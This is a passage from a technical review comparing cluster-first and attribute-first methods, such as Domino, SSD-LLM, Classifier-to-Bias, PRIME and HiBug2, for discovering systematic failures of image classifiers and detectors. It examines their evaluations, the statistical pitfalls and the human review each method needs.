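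The researchers judged 61.6% of Domino's BERT descriptions and 33.3% of its OFA descriptions to be nonsensical or not about the category, and left them out of the averages. Examples include "a photo of skiing at sandal" and "keith lemon and david bowie", where "lemon" is a surname. According to the lists in the paper's appendix, the BERT averages cover only 11 descriptions for ViT-H/14, none of them about sandals, and 10 for ResNet-50, none of them about lemons. AdaVision's averages cover all 30 of its topics, such as "broom in closet" and "wine bottle in a suit case".

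The OFA captions made more sense than the BERT ones, but the failure rate went up for only one of the two classifiers, so bad wording can't be Domino's only problem. Either the clusters had no common cause, or the captions described the wrong feature.

Most of the weakness that users found with AdaVision on LAION-5B carried over to another source of pictures. ViT-H/14 got 72.6% of new LAION-5B pictures of the topics right, and 76.7% when tested on 50 pictures per topic from Google's image search. Retraining ViT-H/14 on 600 pictures from the 30 topics raised its accuracy on new LAION-5B pictures of those topics to 91.2%, while retraining it on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six categories raised it to only 82.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4% after the first retraining and 88.5% after the second.

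ResNet-50 did badly on topics that users had found by testing a different classifier. This suggests that some of AdaVision's topics, probably including a banana next to a smoothie, are hard for image classifiers in general. These failures still matter to a developer, but a method could score well in this evaluation by listing difficult situations without revealing much about the particular classifier.

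### How much the language model contributed to AdaVision

One of the paper's experiments used 12 fixed, broad topics, such as "a photo of a lemon", instead of ideas from GPT-3. The researchers looked at 100 pictures for each topic. Searches that used earlier failures found significantly more new failures than searches that used only the topic's wording. This improvement came from CLIP and from a person marking the answers.

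In the main user study, 40 people with some training in machine learning tested classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. Each person used the full tool on one category and a reduced version on another, without GPT-3's suggestions, the adaptive search or the automatic labels. They found close to twice as many failures with the full tool. With the full tool, 28 of the 40 found at least one topic that reached the study's threshold of eight or ten failures, compared with 16 using the reduced version.

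The researchers removed three features at once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from GPT-3. In a survey, 24 of the 34 people who used the suggestions found them helpful for exploring, but this doesn't show that the suggestions helped them find more failures. And 16 people had found a serious weakness using a search box and their own ideas.

Even in the reduced version, people still rejected poor suggestions, noticed what the failures had in common and rewrote the topics. Gao and colleagues say GPT-3's suggestions don't need to be precise, since users can ignore the irrelevant ones. A high failure rate for AdaVision's final topics is therefore evidence about a person and a language model working together. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent (2025)* describes a system in which an automated agent guides the search instead. The agent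 writes several hypotheses about a classifier, tests them in experiments and reports a bias only when it is confident. Comparing such an agent with AdaVision's users would help to separate the person's contribution from the language model's. GPT-3 is also far weaker than current language models, so its contribution in 2022 may be a poor guide to what a newer model could add.

### SSD-LLM reads captions of the whole dataset

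Luo, An and colleagues (2024), in *LLM as Dataset Analyst*, removed people from the search and based their evaluation on Gao and colleagues'. Their method, SSD-LLM, is attribute-first. A multimodal model, LLaVA, writes a detailed caption for each image. GPT-4 then reads random batches of captions, suggests attributes that distinguish them, such as action or location, and merges the suggestions across batches. For each attribute, it reads more batches and lists the possible tags.

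Next, to check the lists, GPT-4 sorts the same caption several times. If the tag varies, this suggests that two tags overlap or that one is missing, so GPT-4 removes the redundant tag or adds a new one. Once the lists are final, GPT-4 gives every caption one tag per attribute. A program computes the classifier's error rate for each combination of tags, and GPT-4 turns the worst combinations into short descriptions.

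GPT-4 receives information about what is in the dataset but none about the classifier's errors until the lists are complete, so it can miss rare features in the same way as HiBug2. In the researchers' tests on another task, the basic setting used ten batches of 20 captions to propose attributes. A feature that appears in one picture out of 200 has a 63% chance of being in at least one of the 200 captioned pictures. The captioner must then mention it, and it must be kept during the merging.

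The table compares SSD-LLM with Domino and B2T on six broad categories, each of which combines several ImageNet classes. It shows how often the classifier failed on images matching each method's descriptions.

| Source | Boat | Bird | Car | Cat | Dog | Truck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.3% | 0.8% | 11.3% | 11.1% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| General prompt | 47.8% | 12.1% | 43.6% | 14.2% | 10.2% | 12.7% | 23.4% |
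| GPT-Suggest | 57.6% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 12.7% | 16.3% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| Domino (BERT) | 76.3% | 42.3% | 54.2% | 33.9% | 24.5% | 29.5% | 43.4% |
| B2T | 77.6% | 30.0% | 58.2% | 36.4% | 19.8% | 33.5% | 42.6% |
| SSD-LLM | 79.3% | 45.7% | 60.3% | 33.0% | 26.5% | 39.6% | 47.4% |

SSD-LLM has the highest average, 47.39%, compared with 43.44% for Domino. It leads in five of the six categories and comes third for cats, behind B2T and Domino. Trucks account for more than 40% of its total lead over Domino, and without them the average lead falls from 3.95 points to 2.7.

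These results don't support a firm conclusion. The main text doesn't give the number of images or descriptions behind each figure, the variation between runs or the name of the classifier. Suppose Luo and colleagues followed the earlier test and used five descriptions per category with 50 images each. If the failure rates of descriptions within a category had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

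20 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 5.2 points

which is larger than the lead. Winning five categories out of six isn't decisive either, since one of two equally good methods would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

The source of the images may also greatly affect the failure rate. The classifier failed on 4.3% of ImageNet's boats but on 47.8% of the boats from the general prompt. Nobody had selected those boats to expose a weakness, so most of the failures on boats may come from a difference between ImageNet and the test pictures. In the AdaVision experiment, though, ordinary web pictures were easier than ImageNet's.

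Domino did much better here than in that experiment. Its descriptions produced a failure rate 20 points higher than the general prompt did, and SSD-LLM's produced one 24 points higher. Domino may have done better because a broad category contains many more validation images than a single class, which would give it more mistakes to cluster. Luo and colleagues still say that Domino's descriptions tend to be meaningless or leave out the category, as Gao and colleagues had found.

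The "GPT-Suggest" row could be the most informative for judging the language model's ideas, but the main text doesn't explain it. If it refers to descriptions GPT wrote without seeing the data, those descriptions were only 5 points better than the general prompt and 15 points worse than Domino's. SSD-LLM's advantage over that row would then come from reading the captions and keeping only the combinations with high error rates. This would fit with GH-ESD, where a program tested the language model's ideas against the detector's errors.

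### Classifier-to-Bias starts from the task description

Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues (2025), in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, went furthest in doing without data. Their method receives a classifier, a list of its classes and a short description of the task. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes attributes and their possible tags for each class, then writes a caption for each tag, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". The program retrieves 20 pictures per caption, either from a collection of 12 million web images called CC12M or through the search engine Bing. It runs the classifier on them and gives each tag the score

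score = accuracy with this tag − average accuracy with the attribute's other tags

Suppose a classifier for high cheekbones is correct on 90% of smiling faces, 80% of neutral ones and 55% of angry ones. The score for "angry" is the accuracy on angry faces minus the average accuracy on the other two groups, or 0.55 − 0.85 = −0.30. The negative score means the classifier does worse on angry faces. Guimard and colleagues report a similar pattern for a real classifier.

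All the test images are new, because the method doesn't start with any. But it uses only 20 per caption, so few that chance differences can easily be counted as biases. If an attribute has two tags and makes no difference to a classifier with 80% accuracy, the accuracies measured on 20 pictures for each tag will still differ by more than 5 points, the threshold for counting a bias, over half the time.

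The method was compared with B2T, which started with much more information because it had each dataset's labelled validation images. The first test used existing annotations as a partial answer key. These were CelebA's attribute labels for faces and, for other images, ImageNet-X's labels for 16 factors, such as orientation, in ImageNet's validation images. An annotated attribute counted as a true bias if it changed the classifier's accuracy by more than 5 points. A method scored a hit if it reported an attribute with a similar name and the right direction of effect.

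| Data and classifier | Method | Hits | Wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, FaceXFormer | B2T | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 10.8% | 7.8% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-X, ResNet-50 | B2T | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, Bing | 7.8% | 8.5% | 83.7% |
| | Classifier-to-Bias, CC12M | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

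Classifier-to-Bias finds more of the annotated biases than B2T in both datasets. On ImageNet-X, however, it is wrong about as often as it is right about whether an attribute makes the classifier better or worse, and the same is true for three other classifiers. The language model names relevant attributes, but the retrieved pictures don't show the direction of their effect. B2T is hardly better at identifying the direction.

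The CelebA result is more convincing, since about 64% of the matches through Bing had the right direction. Reporting a great many attributes doesn't explain the result, because 14.2% of the biases that Classifier-to-Bias reported through Bing matched an annotated one in the right direction, compared with 6.6% for B2T. But the language model had some help from the task description, which mentioned age, gender, expression, glasses, hats, facial hair and skin tone, according to the supplement to *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS* (2025). Most of these closely resemble CelebA's annotated attributes. The ImageNet description contained no such hints.

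Even with those hints, the language model's lists covered only about 29% of the annotated biases in CelebA and 33% of those in ImageNet-X, so most misses happened before the program retrieved any pictures. The real coverage may be higher, because attributes counted as matching only if the embeddings of their short phrases had a similarity of at least 0.9. Lowering this threshold to 0.8 raised hits on CelebA through Bing from 12.3% to 22.7%, but it also raised matches with the wrong direction from 6.9% to 17.3%.

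Guimard and colleagues applied the same threshold of 0.05 to both methods, although B2T's score measures a difference in CLIP similarity and the other method's score measures a difference in accuracy. This could have put B2T at a disadvantage, but it doesn't seem to explain the result, since lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised B2T's hits on CelebA to only 6.0%.

A second test needs no annotations. The researchers used LLaVA to label which validation images had each reported attribute, then checked whether the classifier's accuracy changed in the reported direction. They gave 1 point if it did, −1 if it changed in the opposite direction and 0 otherwise. On CelebA, Classifier-to-Bias averaged 0.22 with Bing and 0.25 with CC12M, compared with 0.10 for B2T. On ImageNet-X, it scored 0.26 to 0.32 with Bing, but with CC12M it was level with B2T at about 0.20. LLaVA's labels are not always reliable.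 When the researchers tested it on the labelled factors in ImageNet-X, it marked a factor as present in about 70% of the cases where the factor was absent.

Retrieval was a larger problem. LLaVA detected both the right class and the right attribute in fewer than half of the retrieved pictures. If a search for a spherical birdhouse returns an ordinary birdhouse or a garden ornament, the measured error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate on spherical birdhouses. Some of the proposed attributes were also useless. For several ImageNet classes, the language model proposed the presence or absence of the object itself as an attribute. These attributes appeared among the strongest biases the method reported, but a classifier is expected to fail to recognize a toaster in a picture without one.

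In a fairer comparison in the supplement, Classifier-to-Bias used pictures from the same labelled images as B2T. Its hits on CelebA barely changed, at 11.4%. On ImageNet-X they fell to between 3.4% and 5.2%, still above B2T's 2.1% to 2.6%. Agreement with LLaVA rose to 0.32 on CelebA and to between 0.40 and 0.48 on ImageNet-X, but this rise is less meaningful because both measurements now used the same images and therefore shared the same mistakes. The lead in hits suggests that access to different pictures wasn't the only reason Classifier-to-Bias did better.

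### PRIME names attributes without a language model's proposals

AdaVision, SSD-LLM and Classifier-to-Bias differ from the methods they beat in at least two ways, because they start with a named attribute and use a language model to propose it. PRIME also starts with a named attribute but doesn't use a language model to propose it, so comparing it with Domino shows how much starting with a name can do without a language model's ideas about what might go wrong.

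Rezaei and colleagues tested this on Living17, which has 88,400 animal photographs in 17 classes. PRIME found 132 combinations of tags on which accuracy was at least 30 points below the accuracy for the class. On new images with the same tags, 86% of these combinations still had a drop of at least 25 points. On CelebA, where the classifier judged whether people were young or old, 79% of the combinations still had a drop of at least 20 points. Accuracy on the black apes hanging from branches was almost the same on the new images, at 41.2% compared with 41.9%.

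That is much better than the HiBug results, where the gap shrank by about half on two of the three tasks. Part of the reason may be PRIME's minimum group size, which was 30 images for Living17 and 50 for CelebA. Chance has less effect on results from larger groups, but a higher minimum also shortens the list of failures.

The same check on Domino used CLIP to find the new images that best matched each of Domino's phrases. Domino's slices did worse than PRIME's, perhaps because some of its descriptions were implausible. For foxes, it returned "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale", along with more plausible phrases about deserts and the Arctic.

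The paper attributes this to the embedding. Two CelebA photographs that share at least five labelled attributes still have a 34% chance of being farther apart there than two photographs picked at random. If shared attributes did not affect distance, the figure would be 50%.

PRIME's success is evidence that naming first helps even when no language model proposes the names. But the order of work may not be the whole explanation, because the check favours PRIME. The tagging model that defined a slice also selected the new images for it. If the model consistently tags pictures with wire fences as "zoo", it will do the same with new pictures, and the slice will pass the check even though its name is wrong. In a small test on 100 butterfly pictures, about 87% of the model's tags were correct, and it found about 82% of those that applied. For Domino's phrases, CLIP selected the new images, and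 its matching is looser. Gao and colleagues made a more even comparison, because a person confirmed that every new picture fitted its description.

Even if a slice holds up on new images, its apparent cause may be wrong. ViT-H/14 tended to answer "microwave" for pictures of bananas on kitchen countertops. The countertop could be responsible, or something else that often appears in kitchens. Changing only the countertop would help settle the question. Repair methods already use image editing. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) detects biases and then edits images to create training examples that go against them.

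Researchers could isolate what a language model adds by running PRIME's search twice on the same classifier, once with the tagging model's own vocabulary and once with attributes from a language model, while keeping the tagging, thresholds and new images the same. None of the comparisons above does this. Luo and colleagues come closest with their GPT-Suggest row, but it changes both the source of the ideas and whether anyone checked them against the classifier's errors.

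## Whether the two approaches find the same failures

Two methods can score equally well in any of these tests and still find different failures, so a developer could find more by running both. A limited search found no study that measures how much the failures found by an attribute-first method and a cluster-first method overlap on the same classifier. The published comparisons provide only indirect evidence, and they are easy to misread because "overlap" can mean several things.

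### Images, descriptions and faults

Two slices can contain the same images, have the same description, or come from the same fault in the model, and any of these can be true without the others.

The usual measure for images is the Jaccard index, the number of images in both slices divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It is 1 for identical slices and 0 for slices with nothing in common.

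In the invented bird example, the classifier got 16 of the 40 waterbirds over land wrong, six in bright light and ten in dim light. Suppose an attribute-first method reports "waterbirds over land in dim light", which covers 16 photographs, including the ten mistakes. A cluster-first method groups only the mistakes and returns eight of them as "birds in sunlit woods", six in bright light and two in dim light. The slices share two photographs, so the index is 2 / (16 + 8 − 2) = 0.09, and their descriptions of the light seem inconsistent. But both slices exist because the classifier relies on a water background to recognize waterbirds, and training it on more waterbirds over land would probably fix both.

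The index can also be low because of how the methods build slices. The attribute-first slice includes six photographs that the classifier got right, which a method that clusters only mistakes can never return. Even a cluster of exactly the ten mistakes in that slice would score 10/16, or 0.63. Comparing only the mistakes avoids this, but then some overlap is likely by chance. Two sets of ten and eight mistakes, each drawn at random from the classifier's 27 mistakes on waterbirds, would share about three.

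Two methods could report the same pictures under different names, so whether their descriptions match depends on the vocabulary. Luo and colleagues, for example, criticize MetaShift for listing "surfboard", "water" and "grass" as separate contexts for dogs, although a dog on a surfboard is usually in the water too. If the matching is automatic, the result also depends on the chosen cutoff, as it did for Guimard and colleagues.

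A shared fault matters most to a developer and is the hardest to establish. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) defines a coherent slice as one where the predictions are wrong for the same reasons. Its method, InfEmbed, estimates how the training examples influenced each prediction and groups images whose predictions were influenced in similar ways. In principle, this could show that two slices share a cause even if they share no images. The user would still have to work out which feature of the training examples was responsible.

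### Two methods on the same classifiers

Konforti and colleagues came closest to the missing study when they tested CB-SLICE, their own cluster-first method. They ran Domino and HiBug2 on the same classifiers and scored both against the same ground truth. Neither method's creators were involved, but the researchers were promoting CB-SLICE.

In one of their datasets, MNIST-Sum, each image shows two handwritten digits from 0 to 3, and the classifier has to give their sum. The researchers planted two failures: pairs of 1s without the red colour that most such pairs had in training, and pairs of 2s, which were rare. The table gives results for an ordinary network. "Whole slice" is the share of all images in the best-matching reported slice that belong to the true slice.

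| Dataset | Domino, Precision@10 | HiBug2, Precision@10 | Domino, whole slice | HiBug2, whole slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

These scores don't show whether the methods found the same failures. Each dataset has two true slices, and Precision@10 averages over them, so a score of 0.6 could mean a method found one slice perfectly and mostly missed the other. Domino and HiBug2 could score the same on CelebA while each found the slice the other missed. Their scores near 0.5 on MNIST-Sum could also come from each finding only one of the two planted failures.

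Whether the two approaches find the same failures also depends on how much of each slice one compares. On Waterbirds, about half of the top ten images in Domino's slice belonged to the true slice, but only 5% of all the images in Domino's slice did.

The low HiBug2 scores are weak evidence against naming attributes first. Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2 the true concept labels, so the test involved neither attributes proposed by a language model nor tagging mistakes. But they searched all classes together, because slices within a single class were too small for Precision@10. In their Waterbirds validation set, only 44 of the 2,766 birds on land backgrounds are waterbirds, so a slice defined by a forest background would be almost entirely landbirds, which the classifier handles well.

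This problem doesn't arise on MNIST-Sum, where the digits determine the class. HiBug2 scored higher than Domino there on all three versions of the classifier, but its scores were still surprisingly low. Both planted failures can be written as combinations of at most three labelled concepts, so an exhaustive search should have found them almost perfectly. Something in the adaptation probably prevented this.

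Konforti and colleagues also print descriptions from CB-SLICE, B2T and Domino side by side. None of the three is an attribute-first method. All three describe slices that CB-SLICE formed, so the images are the same by design, but the descriptions still differ. For one group of landbirds that the classifier took for waterbirds, B2T and Domino returned backgrounds such as "beach" and "ocean", while CB-SLICE's concepts included "medium size" and "no black bill". For a group of women labelled as men, B2T returned "native" and Domino returned "man".

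Konforti and colleagues argue that the background can't fully explain the errors on landbirds, since the classifier got about 80% of landbirds over water right. For another slice of misclassified landbirds, they point out that about 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are waterbirds. Background and size may both contribute to the errors. But CB-SLICE chooses the concepts that most affect which cluster an image belongs to, and these may not be the concepts that most affect the predicted label. Changing the size concept and checking whether the predicted label changes would test the size explanation directly.

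### One fault can produce many slices

A method can also report one fault several times under different names. In MetaShift, the known bias for cats is towards indoor scenes, and the three closest hypotheses that Ghosh and colleagues list for LADDER are televisions, windows and beds. A cluster-first method might return a single group of outdoor cats. A count of findings would then show three failures for LADDER and one for the cluster-first method, although both point to the same bias.

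To test whether slices are separate faults, Chen and colleagues fixed one of them. They chose white, sitting teddy bears, which their ResNet18 bear classifier got right half the time. They trained the classifier for 20 more passes on 20 matching images from outside the validation set, then measured its accuracy again.

| Validation images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen slice | 0.500 | 0.875 |
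| Slices that overlap with it in a tag | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| Slices that don't overlap with it | 0.829 | 0.791 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs, because fixing one also helped related slices. They attribute the drop in performance elsewhere to overfitting.

The experiment covers only one slice, and the two accuracies are consistent with a slice of just 16 images. It also has no control in which the classifier trains on 20 other teddy bears. The extra training may simply have made the classifier more likely to answer "teddy bear". That would raise its accuracy on other teddy bears and lower it on real bears, which could produce much the same results.

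Even without this experiment, there is a case against counting slices, because one fault can produce many of them. Suppose a classifier fails on white teddy bears whatever else is in the picture, and there are ten other attributes with three tags each. "White" can then combine with two other tags in 45 × 9 = 405 ways. If every combination has enough images, this one fault can produce up to 405 three-tag slices before filtering. Three such faults could produce more than the 1,086 slices that HiBug2 reported for this classifier.

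Cluster-first methods can make the opposite mistake and merge several faults into a single cluster, as Plumb and colleagues found. The user also often sets the number of clusters in advance. So if HiBug2 returns a thousand slices and Domino returns ten, HiBug2 hasn't necessarily found a hundred times as many faults. Researchers could learn more by fixing the model's errors on a slice that one method found and checking whether the other method's slices improve more than they do after training on random images of the same class.

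Chen and colleagues also ran HiBug2 on several models and checked how many of the worst 10% of slices the models had in common. The overlap was 86% for four object detectors, 73% for four sizes of one pose estimator and 31% for three bear classifiers. These figures compare models rather than methods. Two random selections of 10% would overlap by about 10%, so even the classifiers agreed more than chance would predict. If the percentages mean the share of one model's list that also appears in another's, they correspond to Jaccard indices of about 0.75, 0.57 and 0.18.

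Chen and colleagues think the detectors agree because some images are inherently difficult, while the classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. The classifiers were also very different. ResNet18 was trained on 500 images per class, while CLIP and BLIP were public models that hadn't been explicitly trained on the dataset. The 86% figure still matters when comparing methods, because if most detectors fail on the same images, two methods may agree because those images are hard, even if neither can find the faults peculiar to one detector.

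### Failures that only one approach might reach

Ghosh and colleagues built a dataset to test whether LADDER could find a failure that a list of objects can't express. They pasted a yellow box and a red box onto every photograph in a bird collection. In 95% of the training images for one class, the yellow box was to the left of the red one, while the other class had the boxes in random positions. The classifier learned to rely on the position of the boxes. LADDER's first hypothesis was the relative position of the red and yellow boxes. Its other four hypotheses included small birds and birds on branches.

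Ghosh and colleagues argue that PRIME would miss this failure because its tagging model only detects whether something is present, and both boxes are always present. The prediction is reasonable, but they give no results for PRIME, Domino or FACTS on these images. GPT-4o's captions also helped LADDER considerably by describing where the boxes were.

Other methods of both types might find the same failure. HiBug2 shows its model pairs of images, so the model could propose "yellow box on the left" as an attribute with the tags "yes" and "no". Clustering might work with the classifier's own embedding, which must contain some information about the boxes' positions if the classifier relies on them.

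LADDER can also use information that isn't in the image. Ghosh and colleagues gave GPT-4o the records of cancer patients whose mammograms the classifier had labelled correctly. The records included the patient's age, any implants, the hospital site, the machine and technical data from the image file's header. GPT-4o proposed attributes, and the researchers checked them against the recorded values. They found an accuracy gap of 19.5% between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and a gap of 10% between two settings of a header field that records whether low pixel values mean white or black.

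A method that clusters only images could miss such differences if they weren't visible in the images. But Ghosh and colleagues don't report running a rival method on this data, and finding these gaps may not require a language model. The records have only about a dozen fields, so a program could compute the error rate for every value of each field. The cause of the gaps is also uncertain, since the header setting may just reflect which machine or hospital produced the image.

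HiBug2 found that BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence. Chen and colleagues say this attribute might have seemed irrelevant before the analysis. They didn't run a cluster-first method on the bear classifiers, so it is unknown whether one would have grouped these pictures together.

Clustering should have the advantage when a visual pattern has no ready name. On MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE found a group of images in which the classifier misclassified the right-hand 3 as a 2 and gave the sum of two 3s as 5. Konforti and colleagues suggest that the classifier confuses some ways of writing a 3 with a 2. The concept labels record which digit is present but not how someone wrote it. An attribute-first search using those labels could find that pairs of 3s have a high error rate, but it couldn't separate the confusing 3s from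 the others.

The researchers ran HiBug2 on this dataset but scored it only on the two planted failures, so the results don't show whether it flagged pairs of 3s. CB-SLICE didn't name the handwriting pattern either. Its keywords describe the mistake, in which the classifier detected a 2 and ruled out a 3, but not what those 3s look like. The group is also small, because the two versions of the classifier that CB-SLICE can analyse got only 17 and 12 of the 250 pairs of 3s wrong. A few badly written digits could account for much of it.

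## How much human review each approach needs

Both approaches need human review. A cluster-first method gives a person a few groups of pictures to interpret, for example by checking whether a group of misread 3s shares a style of handwriting. An attribute-first method names its own groups, but it may return a thousand of them, and a person has to sort out the many that overlap or arose by chance. No published user study seems to have timed people with both kinds of tool, so any comparison of the total effort rests partly on assumptions.

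| Task | Cluster-first | Attribute-first |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a cluster | Yes, or checking a name that a program wrote | No |
| Checking tags | No | Yes, especially for small slices |
| Discarding false leads | Clusters with no shared feature, and wrong descriptions | Slices that did badly by chance or because of wrong tags |
| Merging duplicates | Sometimes, but some clusters need splitting | Nearly always |
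| Deciding what to fix | Yes | Yes |

Mixed methods such as LADDER need less human review because they produce short lists of hypotheses that are already in words. In LADDER, people are not involved in the discovery stage, but domain experts, such as clinicians, validate the hypotheses before anyone corrects the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the validation subjective.

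A developer can also skip the review and let HiBug2 choose new training images automatically, as in its repair experiment. This may be enough to improve a classifier, but telling a hospital which patients the classifier fails on still requires human review.

### Can people describe a cluster correctly?

Johnson and colleagues tested whether people can turn a cluster into a correct statement about a model. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 network to recognise objects in COCO, without planting any failures, and chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four groups of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 slices.

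The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each worked through 12 slices, and three students saw each slice. For each slice, they saw the top 20 pictures, with the model's mistakes outlined in red, but didn't know which method had produced the slice. They described in words one group on which the model did badly, selected the pictures that fitted the description, and rated how difficult the slice was to describe. The session took 30 to 55 minutes.

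This gave the researchers 180 descriptions to check. For each one, they used CLIP to rank pictures of the same object by how well they matched the description. They looked through up to 80 of these and kept up to 40 that matched. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the 100 pictures closest to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". The researchers excluded descriptions with fewer than 15 matching pictures and say that 136 remained, although the counts in their appendix add up to 138.

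| Source of slices | Correct descriptions | Pictures that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The students also found the clusters easier to describe than the random errors. The only statistically significant difference in the share of correct descriptions was between Domino and the random errors. This result is fairly convincing because the researchers had created PlaneSpot themselves and had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

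The percentages are less reliable because they depend on how the researchers searched for matching pictures. CLIP tends to rank pictures higher when the object is easy to see. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli pictures. When the researchers used all pictures of the object as the comparison, Domino's score fell to 53% and the baseline's to 20%. A different search method raised them to 89% and 48%. Domino came first and random errors last every time. The matching pictures also came from the same collection as the slices, so some mistakes that a student had already seen may have counted as evidence for the student's description.

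Cluster descriptions that fitted most of the pictures were no more likely to be correct than cluster descriptions in general. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all cluster descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the clusters left out similar pictures that the model got right, as in the worked example for Domino.

People also interpreted the same cluster differently. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters, such as one of broccoli on pizza, and three different descriptions for 30%. In a pilot study that let people write freely, some described a single cluster as two groups, such as silhouetted giraffes and giraffes with a striped animal. The main study required each description to cover a single group, so it may have hidden clusters that needed splitting.

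The study shows that clustering can help people find natural failures, but that they should check a description before acting on it. About a quarter of the descriptions of Domino's slices were wrong, as were about half of the descriptions of PlaneSpot's. Checking a description can take more work than writing it, since it meant looking at up to 80 pictures instead of 20. Checking also required written rules for what counted as a match. For "people feeding a giraffe", a picture matched only if it included a person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had some in its mouth.

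Johnson and colleagues did not test an attribute-first method. Having names already attached to the slices would probably have reduced the disagreement between students, but the model may not actually underperform on a slice just because it has a clear name.

### Long lists and chance

HiBug2 listed 1,086 error slices for the ResNet18 bear classifier, 499 for the CLIP one and 384 for the BLIP one. Each slice combined three attributes. The lists were longer for other tasks, with 11,357 slices for the smallest of four pose estimators.

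Chen and colleagues searched 850 images of each kind of bear, or 4,250 in total. If ResNet18 were as accurate on these images as on a separate test set (78%), it would misclassify about 935 of them, which is fewer than the 1,086 slices on the list. Reviewing just ten images per slice would take 10,860 viewings, many of them of the same images.

Some of these slices probably arose by chance. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, a group of ten images, the smallest that HiBug2 reports, needs at least five mistakes to meet its 20-point cutoff. If the mistakes are random, the probability is

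P = Σ C(10, k) · 0.22ᵏ · 0.78¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.048, summed over k = 5 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from ten. About 5% of random groups would therefore count as error slices, or about 480 out of 10,000 groups. The share falls quickly as groups get larger:

| Images in the group | Share at least 20 points below average by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 20 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% |

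We can't tell from these figures how many of the 1,086 slices are flukes. Many slices contain more than the minimum number of images, and slices overlap, so flukes would tend to occur together. HiBug2's comparison with parent slices probably removes some flukes. But the experiment with white teddy bears suggests that ResNet18's accuracy on the images used for the search may have been nearer 83%. Four mistakes in ten images would then be enough to flag a slice, and the share flagged by chance would rise to about 7%.

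A developer could raise the minimum size to 20 images, but this would also remove rare failures that are real. Testing each slice again on new images is better. If a group must be flagged twice, on separate images, the number of random groups of ten flagged by chance drops from 480 in 10,000 to about 23. A program can do this without anyone looking at the slices, if the developer has enough labelled images.

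As with PRIME, a second test won't catch consistent tagging mistakes. HiBug2 automatically checks that every tag is on the list for its attribute, and it uses GPT to look for overlapping attributes. Neither check can detect that a bear tagged "sitting" is standing, so someone has to compare a sample of the tags with the pictures.

### Merging duplicates

Repairing one HiBug2 slice also improved related slices, so a reviewer has to work out which slices describe the same problem. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how much a list of slices can shrink. The paper compares VISLIX, a cluster-first tool for object detectors, with ConceptSlicer, an attribute-first tool that tags images with a fixed list of visual concepts, such as "bus" and "person", instead of concepts proposed by a language model.

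ConceptSlicer found nine slices on which a car detector's accuracy was at least 5% below average. The researchers discarded the visually inconsistent slices and merged those that overlapped heavily, which left aeroplanes, buses and motorcycles. Some slices overlapped because ConceptSlicer had given the same object several labels.

All three matched slices that VISLIX had found by clustering the same detector's errors. VISLIX returned 13 slices, including overlapping cars and cars with open bonnets, which ConceptSlicer missed. This is a rare direct comparison of what the two approaches find, but it covers only one detector, and VISLIX's creators judged the matches. It is also weak evidence about methods that use a language model, because a language model could have proposed "overlapping cars" as an attribute.

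### Tools that let people correct the slices

Some participants in Johnson and colleagues' study wanted to see more pictures and test their descriptions, and VISLIX lets users do both. It clusters a detector's errors into slices by the appearance of each object and its surroundings. A vision-language model then answers questions about each error, and GPT-3.5 asks follow-up questions and summarises the answers into an explanation of the slice.

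Six experts in driver assistance and autonomous driving tried the tool. After a ten-minute tutorial, they explored the slices for 30 minutes. Three of them worked on the car and person detectors, which had 37 slices in total, so they would have had less than 50 seconds per slice if they had looked at every one.

The experts still had a lot to correct. One removed trucks from a slice about buses. Another noticed a dense patch of images of people with horses that the clustering hadn't reported as a slice. Some apparent errors were labelling mistakes, where the detector had found a car that the labeller had missed. The developer should then fix the labels instead of the detector. The explanations could also be wrong. One said that a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but more likely they hid part of the dog or the detector had found only part of it.

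Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, describe a similar tool for studying what CLIP associates with particular groups of people or objects. It doesn't measure classification errors. A user enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO", and the program selects the pictures that best match the first. It then gives each picture the score

ΔC = percentile rank for "CEO" − percentile rank for "person"

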